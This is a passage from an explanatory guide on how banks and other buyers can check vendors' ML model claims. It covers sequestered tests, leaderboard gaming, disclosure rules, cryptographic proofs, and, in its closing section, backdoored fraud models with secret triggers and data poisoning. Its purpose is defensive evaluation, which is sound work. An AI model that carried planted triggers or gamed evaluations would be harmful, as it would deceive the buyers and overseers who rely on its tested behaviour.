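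Real campaigns are often less perfect than this. An alarm based on input drift might detect two hundred extra monthly charges as a rise in that kind of payment, but a popular new subscription service would cause the same rise.

### When the estimates help, and what a few labels add

The methods are most useful when the bank knows why its data have changed. If it takes over a business whose customers shop mostly online, it can reweight the supplier's results months before the chargebacks arrive. When it doesn't know the cause, it can calculate the result under several assumptions. In the example where the flagged share doubled, precision was 15% under one assumption and 58% under the other. A bank that needs 10% precision can keep using the model if either assumption is right, but a bank that needs 30% has to get labels.

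Unlabelled data can show where those labels would be most useful. In the two-worlds example, an investigator who checked 1,000 random unflagged payments in world B would find about two frauds, with a 12% chance of finding none. Suppose instead that the bank has noticed a rise in small monthly charges, of which there are 2,000. In world B a tenth of these are fraudulent, so 100 random checks within that group would find about ten frauds and almost certainly at least one. The bank should still check some payments outside that group, because it won't notice every new method of fraud.

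A small labelled sample can also correct an estimate made without labels. One version of this is called prediction-powered inference:

error = average predicted error on all new cases + average of (actual − predicted error) on the labelled ones

Suppose a method predicts a 4% error rate across 100,000 cases. The bank labels a random sample of 500, for which the method predicted a 3.5% error rate, and finds that the model got 5.5% wrong. The prediction for the sample was 2 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all the cases is 4% + 2% = 6%. This is slightly higher than the sample's 5.5% because, by chance, the sample's predicted error rate was lower than average.

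The correction works even if the method's assumption is false, because the bank can measure the method's average error on the labelled cases. Good predictions narrow the uncertainty, but useless ones can widen it unless the bank gives them less weight. If the predictions explain half of the variation in errors, 500 labels give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without the predictions. To estimate recall, the bank would apply the same correction to the estimated number of frauds among unflagged payments, where it would need a larger sample because frauds are so rare.

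The labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases the bank wants to know about, or a sample drawn with known probabilities. Customer complaints don't qualify, because customers notice some kinds of fraud more readily than others. Labels for March's payments correct the estimate only for March, so if fraudsters find a new method in April, the bank needs labels from April to detect it.

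## Independent tests on data the supplier has not seen

A buyer that runs its own test pays for every label and may wait months for enough positive cases. A third party can collect labelled cases once and test every supplier's model on them. In a sequestered test, each supplier gives the third party a runnable model. The third party runs it on data that neither suppliers nor buyers see, and releases only the scores.

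Such a test rules out several faults that inflate a supplier's own figure. The supplier can't train on the cases, tune its threshold on them or leave out the difficult ones. All the models also face the same cases, so a buyer can compare them. The supplier does have to trust the tester with its software, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count theft of the model among the risks of outside evaluation. (A supplier that won't take the risk may be able to prove a test score cryptographically, which the next section covers.)

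### NIST's face recognition evaluations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs some of the best-known sequestered tests. As early as 2006, it tested face recognition on images that NIST says researchers and developers had not seen before. For years it held a test every two to four years. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), in 2017 it began accepting entries at any time because companies wanted more frequent results. The programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, describes the tests as free, open to developers worldwide, and neither a certification nor a procurement.

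*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules for NIST's face recognition tests. NIST later renamed the programme but kept its procedures. A developer sends software with the trained model fixed inside it. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it receives, because customers usually run such products as shipped. The software also may not contact a server or open any other connection. If NIST catches it trying to do so, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Before the real test, NIST runs the software on a few validation images and checks that the outputs match those the developer got from the same images.

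In verification, one of the two tasks, the software compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. The pair counts as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that fall below the threshold, so it equals one minus recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. NIST fixes the FMR, for example at one in a million, and reports each algorithm's FNMR at that setting, so a supplier can't quote one error rate without the other.

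In a search, the software compares one photograph with a whole gallery. The largest gallery that NIST (2021) used held mugshots of 12 million people. NIST scores searches in two ways. Without a threshold, as in NIST's example of a police investigation, the software returns its best candidates for a human reviewer, and NIST counts how often it misses the right one. With a threshold, as in NIST's example of aircraft boarding, the software returns only candidates that match closely enough, and NIST also counts how often it returns somebody when the person photographed isn't in the gallery.

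Few buyers could measure such low error rates themselves. Under the rule of three, showing that a false match rate is below one in a million takes about three million comparisons of different people with no false matches. A collection covering 10,000 people provides about 50 million such comparisons, but those that share a person aren't independent.

### How much the photograph matters

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises NIST's verification results as of October 2026, covering one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology is one of the competitors. The table gives the lowest and the median FNMR for each kind of photograph.

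| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
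| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |

The kiosk photographs come from unattended cameras. Many show the face tilted downwards, and some cut off part of it or include other people in the background. At the same FMR, the median FNMR is 30 times as high for kiosk photographs as for mugshots. The choice of supplier also matters more when the photographs are poor. The median FNMR is about twice the lowest for mugshots, but about 17 times the lowest for pairs of border photos. A border agency could therefore get many more false non-matches by picking an average algorithm instead of the best, while a buyer with a well-lit photo booth could pick almost any decent one.

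Twelve years between mugshots makes no difference to the lowest FNMR and raises the median by about 40%. Everyone in the mugshot collection is an adult, so a school or a youth prison would learn little from these results about how well software copes with ageing. Grother also reports searches for people first photographed as young teenagers. One algorithm missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys ten years later. These rates don't belong in the table because searching is a different task from comparing two photographs. Grother finds the best accuracy for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60, but some algorithms do much better than others.

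NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions, such as pose, lighting and sharpness, within which an algorithm works. Outside that range, even false matches can increase. When he reduced images of faces to 32 by 24 pixels, images of different people got high similarity scores.

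Suppliers tend to quote ranks, which leave out all of this. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first in most of the search scenarios, and ROC (2025) that it ranked first among Western suppliers, and third worldwide, for comparing visa and border photos. Ranks also change with the type of photograph. In March 2026 a newer ROC algorithm came fourth on mugshots but 14th on faces turned at different angles, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports. A buyer should look up the error rate for the type of photograph closest to what its own cameras produce. If none is close, the test can't replace a trial.

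### Antivirus products and later malware

Antivirus laboratories have to test products against attackers who change their methods every week. For years some of them did this by freezing the products' updates before the test. In the RAP ("reactive and proactive") test run by Virus Bulletin, a British testing organisation, suppliers submitted their products with the latest updates by a deadline. Virus Bulletin then measured detection on four sets of malware, three from the weeks before the deadline and one from the week after it. The fourth set provided a time-ordered test on data that didn't exist when the supplier submitted the product. The drop in detection on that set showed how much each product's detection depended on the supplier having already seen the malware.

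SE Labs, another British laboratory, tested a gap much longer than a week in its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018). It used a version of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program based on machine learning, with a model from May 2015 and updates blocked. It then tested the program on malware that became notorious later, including WannaCry and NotPetya. The model recognised threats that appeared an average of 25 months, and up to 33 months, after it.

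A lead of 25 months on famous malware is impressive for a frozen model, but it doesn't measure the share of ordinary malware the program would have missed in those months. The test also used only a handful of malware families. Cylance commissioned it, which is a reason to want a second test from somebody else.

The laboratories have largely dropped frozen tests from their regular programmes, mainly because much of an antivirus product now runs on the supplier's servers instead of the customer's computer. The program checks unfamiliar files against those servers, which the supplier updates all day. A laboratory can freeze the local copy but not the servers. If it cuts the connection, it tests the product in a state in which few customers use it.

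The laboratories therefore mostly test connected, up-to-date products on current malware. The results reflect both the model and the work of the supplier's staff, which is the right combination to measure for a buyer whose computers will also be online. They will hold next year only if the supplier keeps up that work. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, reports offline detection separately in its Malware Protection Test, and some products catch far fewer files offline. For a factory that keeps its machines off the internet, the offline results are the relevant ones.

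When a product uses the connection to ask its server about a test file, the supplier learns something about the file and may get a copy of it. An antivirus laboratory therefore needs new malware for every round, whereas NIST can keep using the same photographs because the software it tests can't communicate with anyone.

### Deepfakes that people actually shared

A deepfake detector estimates whether a video, recording or image is AI-generated or altered. Developers had usually tested detectors on collections that researchers built with known generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) instead used material that circulated in 2024, gathered from social media users and TrueMedia.org, a public detection service. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

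Open-source detectors' AUROC was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector whose AUROC drops from nearly 1 to about 0.5 is doing little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but even the best did not match human forensic analysts. The best commercial video detector classified about 78% of videos correctly.

The commercial products may have outperformed the open ones because their models are better, because their suppliers trained them on more recent fakes, including some circulating at the time, or both. The open models had not been updated since their developers published them. Open models improved when the researchers retrained them on part of the new collection, which suggests that much of the original failure came from old training data. People also tend to send a checking service material that they find hard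 to judge, so the collection may be more difficult than what a newspaper or an insurer ordinarily receives.

Chandra and colleagues released the collection, so any detector a supplier has trained since then may have learned from it. It is therefore no longer a reliable test on unseen data, and a buyer in 2026 should ask for results on fakes from 2026.

Detectors are still weak on unfamiliar generators. Grother's slides from June 2026 cover morphs, which are photographs that blend two faces so that two people can share a passport. A program that looks at a single photograph can detect morphs from a generator it has trained on, but this ability doesn't carry over to morphing methods it hasn't seen. It carries over better when the program can also compare the passport with a live photograph of the traveller, because it can then check the person's identity instead of looking for traces of a particular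 tool. Malware detectors that examine behaviour have a similar advantage.

### How a secret test wears out

A public test can become unreliable as soon as a developer trains on its answers. Keeping the test secret makes it useful for longer, but every score reported to the developer reveals a little about the hidden labels.

Suppose a test has 1,000 secret cases, half of them positive. A supplier submits 200 models, each of which uses a different rule to turn inputs into random-looking yes or no answers, always giving the same answer to the same input. Their scores scatter around 50%, typically by about 1.6 percentage points. The supplier then reverses every model that scored below 50% and combines all 200 by majority vote. The combined model will score about 64% on the secret test and 50% on any other cases, even though the supplier has never seen a test case. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt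 described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015).

Honest suppliers can do a weaker version of this without meaning to. If they submit often and keep every change that raises the score, some of those changes will have worked only by luck on those particular test cases.

NIST defends its tests by limiting the number of attempts. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, revised April 2025) allows one submission every four months for the main face recognition tests. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing time. At that pace, 200 submissions would take about 66 years. A company could try to enter under several names, but NIST requires a signed agreement, an organisational email address and a website of some substance. A larger test set also helps. With a million independent cases instead of 1,000, the combined model above would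 score only about 50.5%.

Under these rules, a jump between submissions is more likely to reflect a real improvement. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* describes an algorithm that rose from 289th to 178th place on visa and border photos in January 2026. It was the third version the developer had entered since 2023, and three scores give a developer too little information about the test data for tuning to explain a rise of that size.

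Blum and Hardt's own solution is to reveal less. Their Ladder works like this:

1. The tester keeps the supplier's best score so far and chooses a step, say five percentage points.
2. When a new model arrives, the tester scores it on the secret cases.
3. If it beats the best score by more than the step, the tester publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the tester repeats the old one.

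With the Ladder, the supplier with 200 random models would probably see a score of 50% every time, because random guesses on 1,000 cases rarely exceed 55%. It would then have no better-scoring models to combine. For k submissions and n cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions has little effect on the error. However, the Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the step.

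The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, applies a similar idea to repeated questions about one dataset. An analyst measures something on the training data, and the mechanism compares the result with the same measurement on the secret data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst gets back the training figure and learns almost nothing about the secret cases. If they disagree, the analyst gets the figure from the secret data with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the tester must replace the secret data.

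Both methods protect against learning from scores about a fixed set of cases. Neither keeps the cases up to date.

### Choosing which result to show

A supplier can also benefit from a test without learning anything from it, by entering many models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, and developers advertise the ranking widely.

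Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could privately test several variants of a model on the leaderboard and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points through chance alone. Google and OpenAI had also each received an estimated fifth of the site's data, which a developer can use to train models that the site's voters like. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor on the same leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome.

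LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was already public and that any developer could submit several variants. It disputed some of the counts and argued that a model's rating after release depends on fresh votes, which correct a lucky start. As LMArena says, new votes will remove 17 points that a variant gained by chance. But votes from the same site can't correct the rating of a variant that suits the site's voters better than it suits other users, and choosing from 27 variants also selects for such variants.

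A bad result is harder to hide at NIST, which publishes a report on each algorithm that completes its test and archives old reports, although its main pages feature only recent entries. A supplier can still run its own tests and submit only the best version. This does not bias NIST's result, because that version has not been tested on NIST's cases before.

### Is it the same model?

The tested model can also differ from the delivered model. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

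Sequestered tests have the same gap, usually for more ordinary reasons. In its 2019 report on searches, NIST described the entries as prototypes from suppliers' laboratories. A supplier may later shrink the model to run on cheaper hardware. In the malware study, shrinking the model cut recall by almost half at an unchanged threshold. According to NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card identy+0001* (2026), which covers a fingerprint search algorithm, the supplier provides the product name and version, and NIST doesn't verify them.

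Judging by Grother's slides, old installations are a bigger problem than deception. He compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. A police force that bought a product in 2014 and never upgraded it can't rely on its supplier's current score.

A buyer can ask for the exact identifier of the tested algorithm and write it into the contract. It can also borrow NIST's validation step, in which the supplier runs the tested algorithm and the product on the same few hundred photographs. The scores should be identical. The buyer still relies on the supplier to run the right algorithm, but a false answer would then be a breach of contract.

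### Someone else's cases

Even an exact copy of the tested model will be used on different people, and its error rate can change as a result. Grother gives the false match rates of one algorithm for men aged 20 to 35, at a single threshold with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men born in Eastern Europe, the algorithm falsely matched two different people about once in 24,000 comparisons. Among men born in the region with the highest rate, it did so about once in 1,550, or about 15 times as often. An airport that set its threshold from the overall figure could get many more false matches than it planned for, depending on who flies there.

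One remedy is to design a test for a particular kind of buyer. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested Cognitec's face recognition software for policing and examined how its performance varied between demographic groups. A police force can learn more from such a test than from a global ranking, though it still needs to check how the software performs with its own cameras.

Keeping test data secret also makes errors in it harder to find. In searches of 12 million mugshots, Grother traces some apparent false matches to people recorded under two identities, so the software had matched them correctly despite the wrong labels. NIST can investigate such cases, but outsiders can't. With a public programming benchmark, by contrast, OpenAI was able to find broken tests by reading them.

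A test's funding can affect its independence. NIST is a government agency and charges suppliers nothing. Commercial antivirus laboratories earn much of their income from the companies whose products they test. A laboratory that annoys these customers may lose them, though this doesn't make its results false. A supplier can also commission a private test and withhold the results if they are poor. The industry's standards body, AMTSO, asks laboratories to publish a test plan and disclose their funding. A buyer should check for both, and whether the supplier could have withdrawn before publication.

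Buyers could avoid the conflict by paying for the test themselves. If ten banks each contributed 30 recent frauds, along with their genuine payments, a third party could test every supplier's sealed model on 300 frauds. The banks would have to keep those frauds out of any supplier-run data pool until the test was over. The recall estimate for all ten banks together would be fairly precise, but each bank's own estimate would still rest on only 30 frauds. If a model caught 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall at that bank would run from about 74% to 97%.

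## Supplier documents and proofs about private data

A bank with only 30 recent fraud cases of its own has to rely partly on what the supplier tells it about the model and the data used to develop it. US bank regulators have advised banks on what to ask suppliers since 2011, and they shortened the list in 2026.

### What US regulators tell banks to ask

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. Model risk is the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, said that banks should validate purchased models just as they validate their own, and review every model at least once a year.

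The FDIC (2024) publishes the old text with minor changes, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the new one. Their passages on suppliers differ as follows:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier should provide | Evidence on design and intended use, test results, limitations, and where use may be problematic | No list. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance |
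| Code, data and methods | The bank may not get full access, and may then rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models | The supplier may withhold all three, but the same principles still apply |
| Training data | The bank should find out how far the data represent its own situation | The bank should understand the data |
| Monitoring by the supplier | Expected, with results disclosed to customers | Not mentioned |
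| Monitoring by the bank | Expected, using the bank's own outcomes | Sound practice, to check that the model is still accurate and fit for purpose |
| Plans in case the supplier withdraws the model | Expected | Not mentioned |

The bank's own task has changed little, but a bank that wants test results from a reluctant supplier can no longer point to a regulator's list. SR 26-2 is also explicitly non-binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The old guidance was formally non-binding too, but it tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations". Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it.

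In 2011 the regulators warned that good results on held-out data are no substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period the developer didn't use. The 2026 text omits this warning, which matters for drift, and lists tests from the development stage among the acceptable forms of outcome analysis. A bank could read that as permission to rely on the supplier's held-out accuracy, although the guidance also recommends continued monitoring.

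The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks probably buy a larger share of their models than large ones do, so the guidance is not mainly meant for many of the banks that most need advice on suppliers. It covers an ordinary machine-learning fraud model but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a coming request for information on banks' use of both. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

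### Disclosure rules in Europe and in US health care

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy. Article 10 requires training and test data that suit the intended setting, but the buyer receives the declared figure rather than the data.

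These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's list expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank will get a declaration for a credit model but may not get one for a fraud model.

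US health care had gone further. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, ONC (2024), which certifies health-record software, required developers to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply as part of that software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes these as "AI model card" requirements (a model card is a short standard description of a model). Developers had to disclose which patients they had left out of the training data and how relevant the training data were to the intended setting. They also had to report performance separately on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere. A developer with no outside results could say so, which is also useful for a hospital to know.

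ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all of these disclosure requirements for predictive tools with effect from 28 December, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the model cards. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Developers may still have to disclose some of the same information under customer contracts, medical-device rules or anti-discrimination law, as the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes. A hospital that wants the disclosures on the old list can include them in its next contract.

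### Which facts bear on shift

Supplier documents can run to hundreds of pages, much of it about algorithms. For a buyer worried about distribution shift, a few facts about the data are worth more:

| Ask for | What it helps the bank work out |
|---|---|
| First and last dates of the training and test cases | Whether the test was time-ordered, and how old the newest fraud is |
| Number of frauds from each bank and country | Whether any of the data resemble its own customers, and whether one source dominates |
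| Cases the supplier left out, and why | Whether the test was easier than real use |
| The definition of fraud, and how long the supplier waited for complaints | Whether both sides would label the same payment in the same way |
| Results for each month and each kind of fraud, in counts | How fast recall fell, and what it would be with the bank's own mix |

The waiting time is easy to overlook, and ignoring it can inflate the reported recall. Suppose a model flags 270 of 300 frauds and staff investigate every flag at once, but half of the 30 missed frauds have not yet led to a complaint when the supplier finalizes its count. The supplier will count 285 frauds and report a recall of 94.7%. A year later, when the remaining complaints have arrived, recall on the same transactions would be 90%. The supplier can make this error without being dishonest, and the bank can find it by asking when the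 transactions took place and when the supplier finalized its count.

The bank can check some of these answers against each other. For example, the monthly counts should add up to the total, and a supplier that claims to have tested on 2026 payments should have frozen the model before those payments were made. But most of the answers describe records that the bank can't see. Researchers have developed several ways to test such claims while keeping the data private.

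### Attesting to a property of the training data

Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, wanted a supplier to be able to prove a simple fact about its training data, such as the share of records about women. A bank might want the same kind of proof for the share of remote payments. Their first method looks for traces of the data in the model's weights:

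1. The buyer takes data of its own from the same population and draws many training sets from them, each with a known share of women.
2. It trains a small model on each set. The researchers trained 1,000.
3. It trains a classifier to tell, from a model's first layer of weights, whether the training data had the required share.
4. It applies this classifier to the supplier's model.

Training the 1,000 models took only 50 minutes to about three hours on one graphics processor, but the method was often inaccurate. The researchers set the classifier to accept no more than 5% of models that lacked the required share. Among models that predict income from census records, it then correctly accepted all those trained only on women. When the requirement was about half women, it accepted only 13% of the models that met it.

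A dishonest supplier can also alter a model's first layer to fool the classifier, then retrain the other layers so that the model loses little accuracy. This attack worked every time on one dataset. Duddu and colleagues then trained the classifier on altered models as well, which stopped the attack completely on that dataset. On the census models, the improved method still accepted up to 35% of altered models, though they call it robust.

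For a buyer worried about shift, the first step is a bigger obstacle than the errors because it requires data from the same population as the supplier's data. The buyer is still trying to find out whether its own population is the same as the supplier's.

The second method gives exact answers. The supplier splits every number in its data into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different companies. The servers can calculate with the shares without either having access to the data. Suppose two banks in the supplier's pool recorded 300 and 150 frauds, and that all sums wrap around to zero at 1,000. The supplier splits 300 into 871 and 429, and 150 into 618 and 532. The first server adds 871 and 618 to get 489, and the second adds 429 and 532 to get 961. The buyer adds the two results and gets 450, the total number of frauds.

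In Duddu and colleagues' scheme, the servers check the required proportion in this way and then retrain the model on the same hidden data, so the supplier can't show one dataset and train on another. The buyer must trust the two companies to follow the procedure and not to pool their shares of the data. Checking the proportion took almost no time or data transfer, but retraining took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 gigabytes. The networks were very small (the one for census records had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units), so retraining a commercial model would take much longer and move much more data.

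To save money, the researchers suggest starting with the cheap method and letting a supplier that fails it ask for the exact one. An honest supplier would then always pass eventually, but up to 5% of unqualified suppliers would still get through the first stage.

Even the exact method, retraining, can check only the fields of the hidden records that the model uses. If the model doesn't use the date of a payment, a supplier could change the year of every payment from 2022 to 2026 and still get the same weights.

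### Sending the question to the data

A simpler approach is for the supplier to run the buyer's questions on its own computers. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried this with OpenMined, which makes privacy software. They used a private collection of over 200,000 documents for training a language model, and an outside evaluator who wanted to know whether it contained information about three biological agents. The procedure was:

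1. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but no real content.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI read the program and approved it.
4. The program ran on the real documents.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary.

Because this was a demonstration, EleutherAI knew which documents the search should have found. For the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the search found 79% of them, and 79% of its hits were correct. For influenza, it found 57%, and only 21% of its hits were correct. A better search would improve these results, but in normal use the evaluator wouldn't know how many documents the search had missed. EleutherAI therefore recommends measuring a query's accuracy elsewhere first.

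Bank records are easier to search than free text because they have fixed fields. A bank could ask how many frauds the training data contain for each month and country. It could also send scrambled versions of its own payments and ask how many match, which would show whether its test cases are in the supplier's pool. These queries need very little computing, and most of the effort is the time people spend reviewing programs and results. The supplier has to review the queries together, because if one counts the frauds at all banks and another counts those at all banks but one, subtraction reveals the missing bank's figure.

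The bank has to trust the supplier to run the approved program on the right data. EleutherAI acknowledges this and lists verifying which program and data were used as future work. A supplier that wanted to hide something could run the program on a cleaner dataset, and the results would look normal.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. With such a processor, a bank and a supplier could test a model together without either showing the other anything:

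1. They agree on a short program that runs the model on the bank's labelled payments and outputs only recall and the false-positive rate.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a statement of exactly which code it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the statement. The supplier then sends the encrypted model and the bank sends the encrypted payments.
4. The program decrypts both inside the sealed area, runs the test, releases the two figures and deletes the rest.

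The result is much like a sequestered test without a human tester. The same hardware could run a query on the supplier's training data and show that the right program ran, but not that the supplier had loaded the right records.

These protections now slow models only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models with the protections switched on. Ordinary processors lost less than 10% of their throughput, and Nvidia's H100 graphics processors lost 4% to 8%. A fraud model is usually far smaller than a language model, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

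Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to the memory of recent Intel and AMD servers and extracted the secret signing keys. An attacker with these keys could forge the statement in step 2. The attack requires physical access, so a supplier that ran the test in its own building could in principle cheat. A bank should therefore insist that the test run on a machine at a cloud company that has no stake in the result.

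### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, apply such proofs to test scores. The supplier begins by publishing a commitment to its model, a short code that hides the weights but fits no other set of weights that anyone could feasibly find. If θ stands for the weights, r for a random number that helps hide them and c for the commitment, the supplier then proves this:

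there are θ and r such that c = Commit(θ, r), and the model with weights θ gets at least a share a of the n test cases right

The same technique works for recall if the n cases are all frauds. The steps are:

1. The supplier publishes c.
2. The bank sends the test payments.
3. The supplier runs the model and produces the score and the proof.
4. The bank checks the proof on an ordinary computer.
5. In use, the supplier can attach a proof to any prediction to show that it came from the same weights.

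The last step would catch a supplier that replaced the model after the trial, as some resellers of language models appear to do. The bank relies on the mathematics behind the commitment and on the software being free of bugs, but it doesn't have to trust a chip or a third party.

The supplier has to commit to a model before it sees the payments. Otherwise, it can commit to a model that is just a list of the frauds among them, and then give a valid proof of 100% recall. It could also try 20 models and commit to the one that happens to score best on those payments.

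Proving time depends heavily on the model. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, proved the accuracy of one decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 cases in 250 seconds. Checking the proof took about 16 seconds. At that rate, a proof covering two million payments would take about 28 hours, and a fraud model made of several hundred trees would take much longer. For neural networks, zkPyTorch, a 2025 system, took 2.2 seconds to prove one output of a mid-sized image classifier and about 150 seconds for each word or word fragment from a language model with eight billion parameters. A bank could reduce the proving time by testing on all its frauds and a random sample of genuine payments.

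Proving that the supplier trained the model correctly takes much more computation. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take over 100 days.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

If the students whose detector Workado sold had attached a zero-knowledge proof to their 98.3% score, the proof would have been valid, because the detector did get that score on academic abstracts. But the proof would not have shown a marketer how well the detector worked on marketing copy.

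These proofs can establish only that a particular model got a given score on a given dataset, or that the dataset has some property a program can calculate. They can't establish that the dataset resembles the bank's payments, because that depends on facts outside the dataset. If the supplier builds a test set in which one payment in ten is fraudulent, it can prove a precision of 91% to a bank that will see a precision of 1% on its own payments.

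If each bank in a pool digitally signed its payments when they occurred, a supplier could prove that its test data were real payments from certain banks and months. The supplier would also have to prove that it had used all of the payments from those months, since otherwise it could pick the easy ones. A bank in Portugal could then be sure that the 300 frauds came from Spanish banks in 2026, but it would still have to judge whether Spanish fraud is similar enough to the fraud it sees.

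No proof can cover next year's fraud, because the data for it don't exist yet. The bank would receive the same valid proof today whether or not fraudsters were about to change their methods.

Proofs rule out invented figures and swapped models, and they let a supplier back up its claims when it has no right to share the records. But most buyers today can answer more of the important questions, at a lower cost, by testing a sealed copy of the model on some fresh labelled cases.

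### Planted triggers

A supplier could do worse than exaggerate. It could build a backdoored model, which works as advertised except when an input contains a secret pattern called a trigger. For example, an employee of a fraud-model supplier might make the model approve any payment of exactly €417.83 made at 03:12:45.

An ordinary test is very unlikely to find this. There are 100,000 possible amounts up to €1,000 and 86,400 seconds in a day, which makes 8.64 billion combinations. If all were equally common, a test on two million payments would have about a 0.02% chance of including the trigger. Even if it did, the bank would see one missed fraud among 30 others. Recall, the false-positive rate and any proof of them would be the same as for a model without the trigger.

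The supplier may not know about the trigger. Many models include components from other companies, and a pool of fraud data contains records from thousands of sources. A gang could make hundreds of small payments with its own cards in some unusual pattern and never dispute them. The payments would enter the pool as genuine, and a model trained on them might learn to classify other payments with that pattern as genuine too.

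*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical method can detect certain triggers. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

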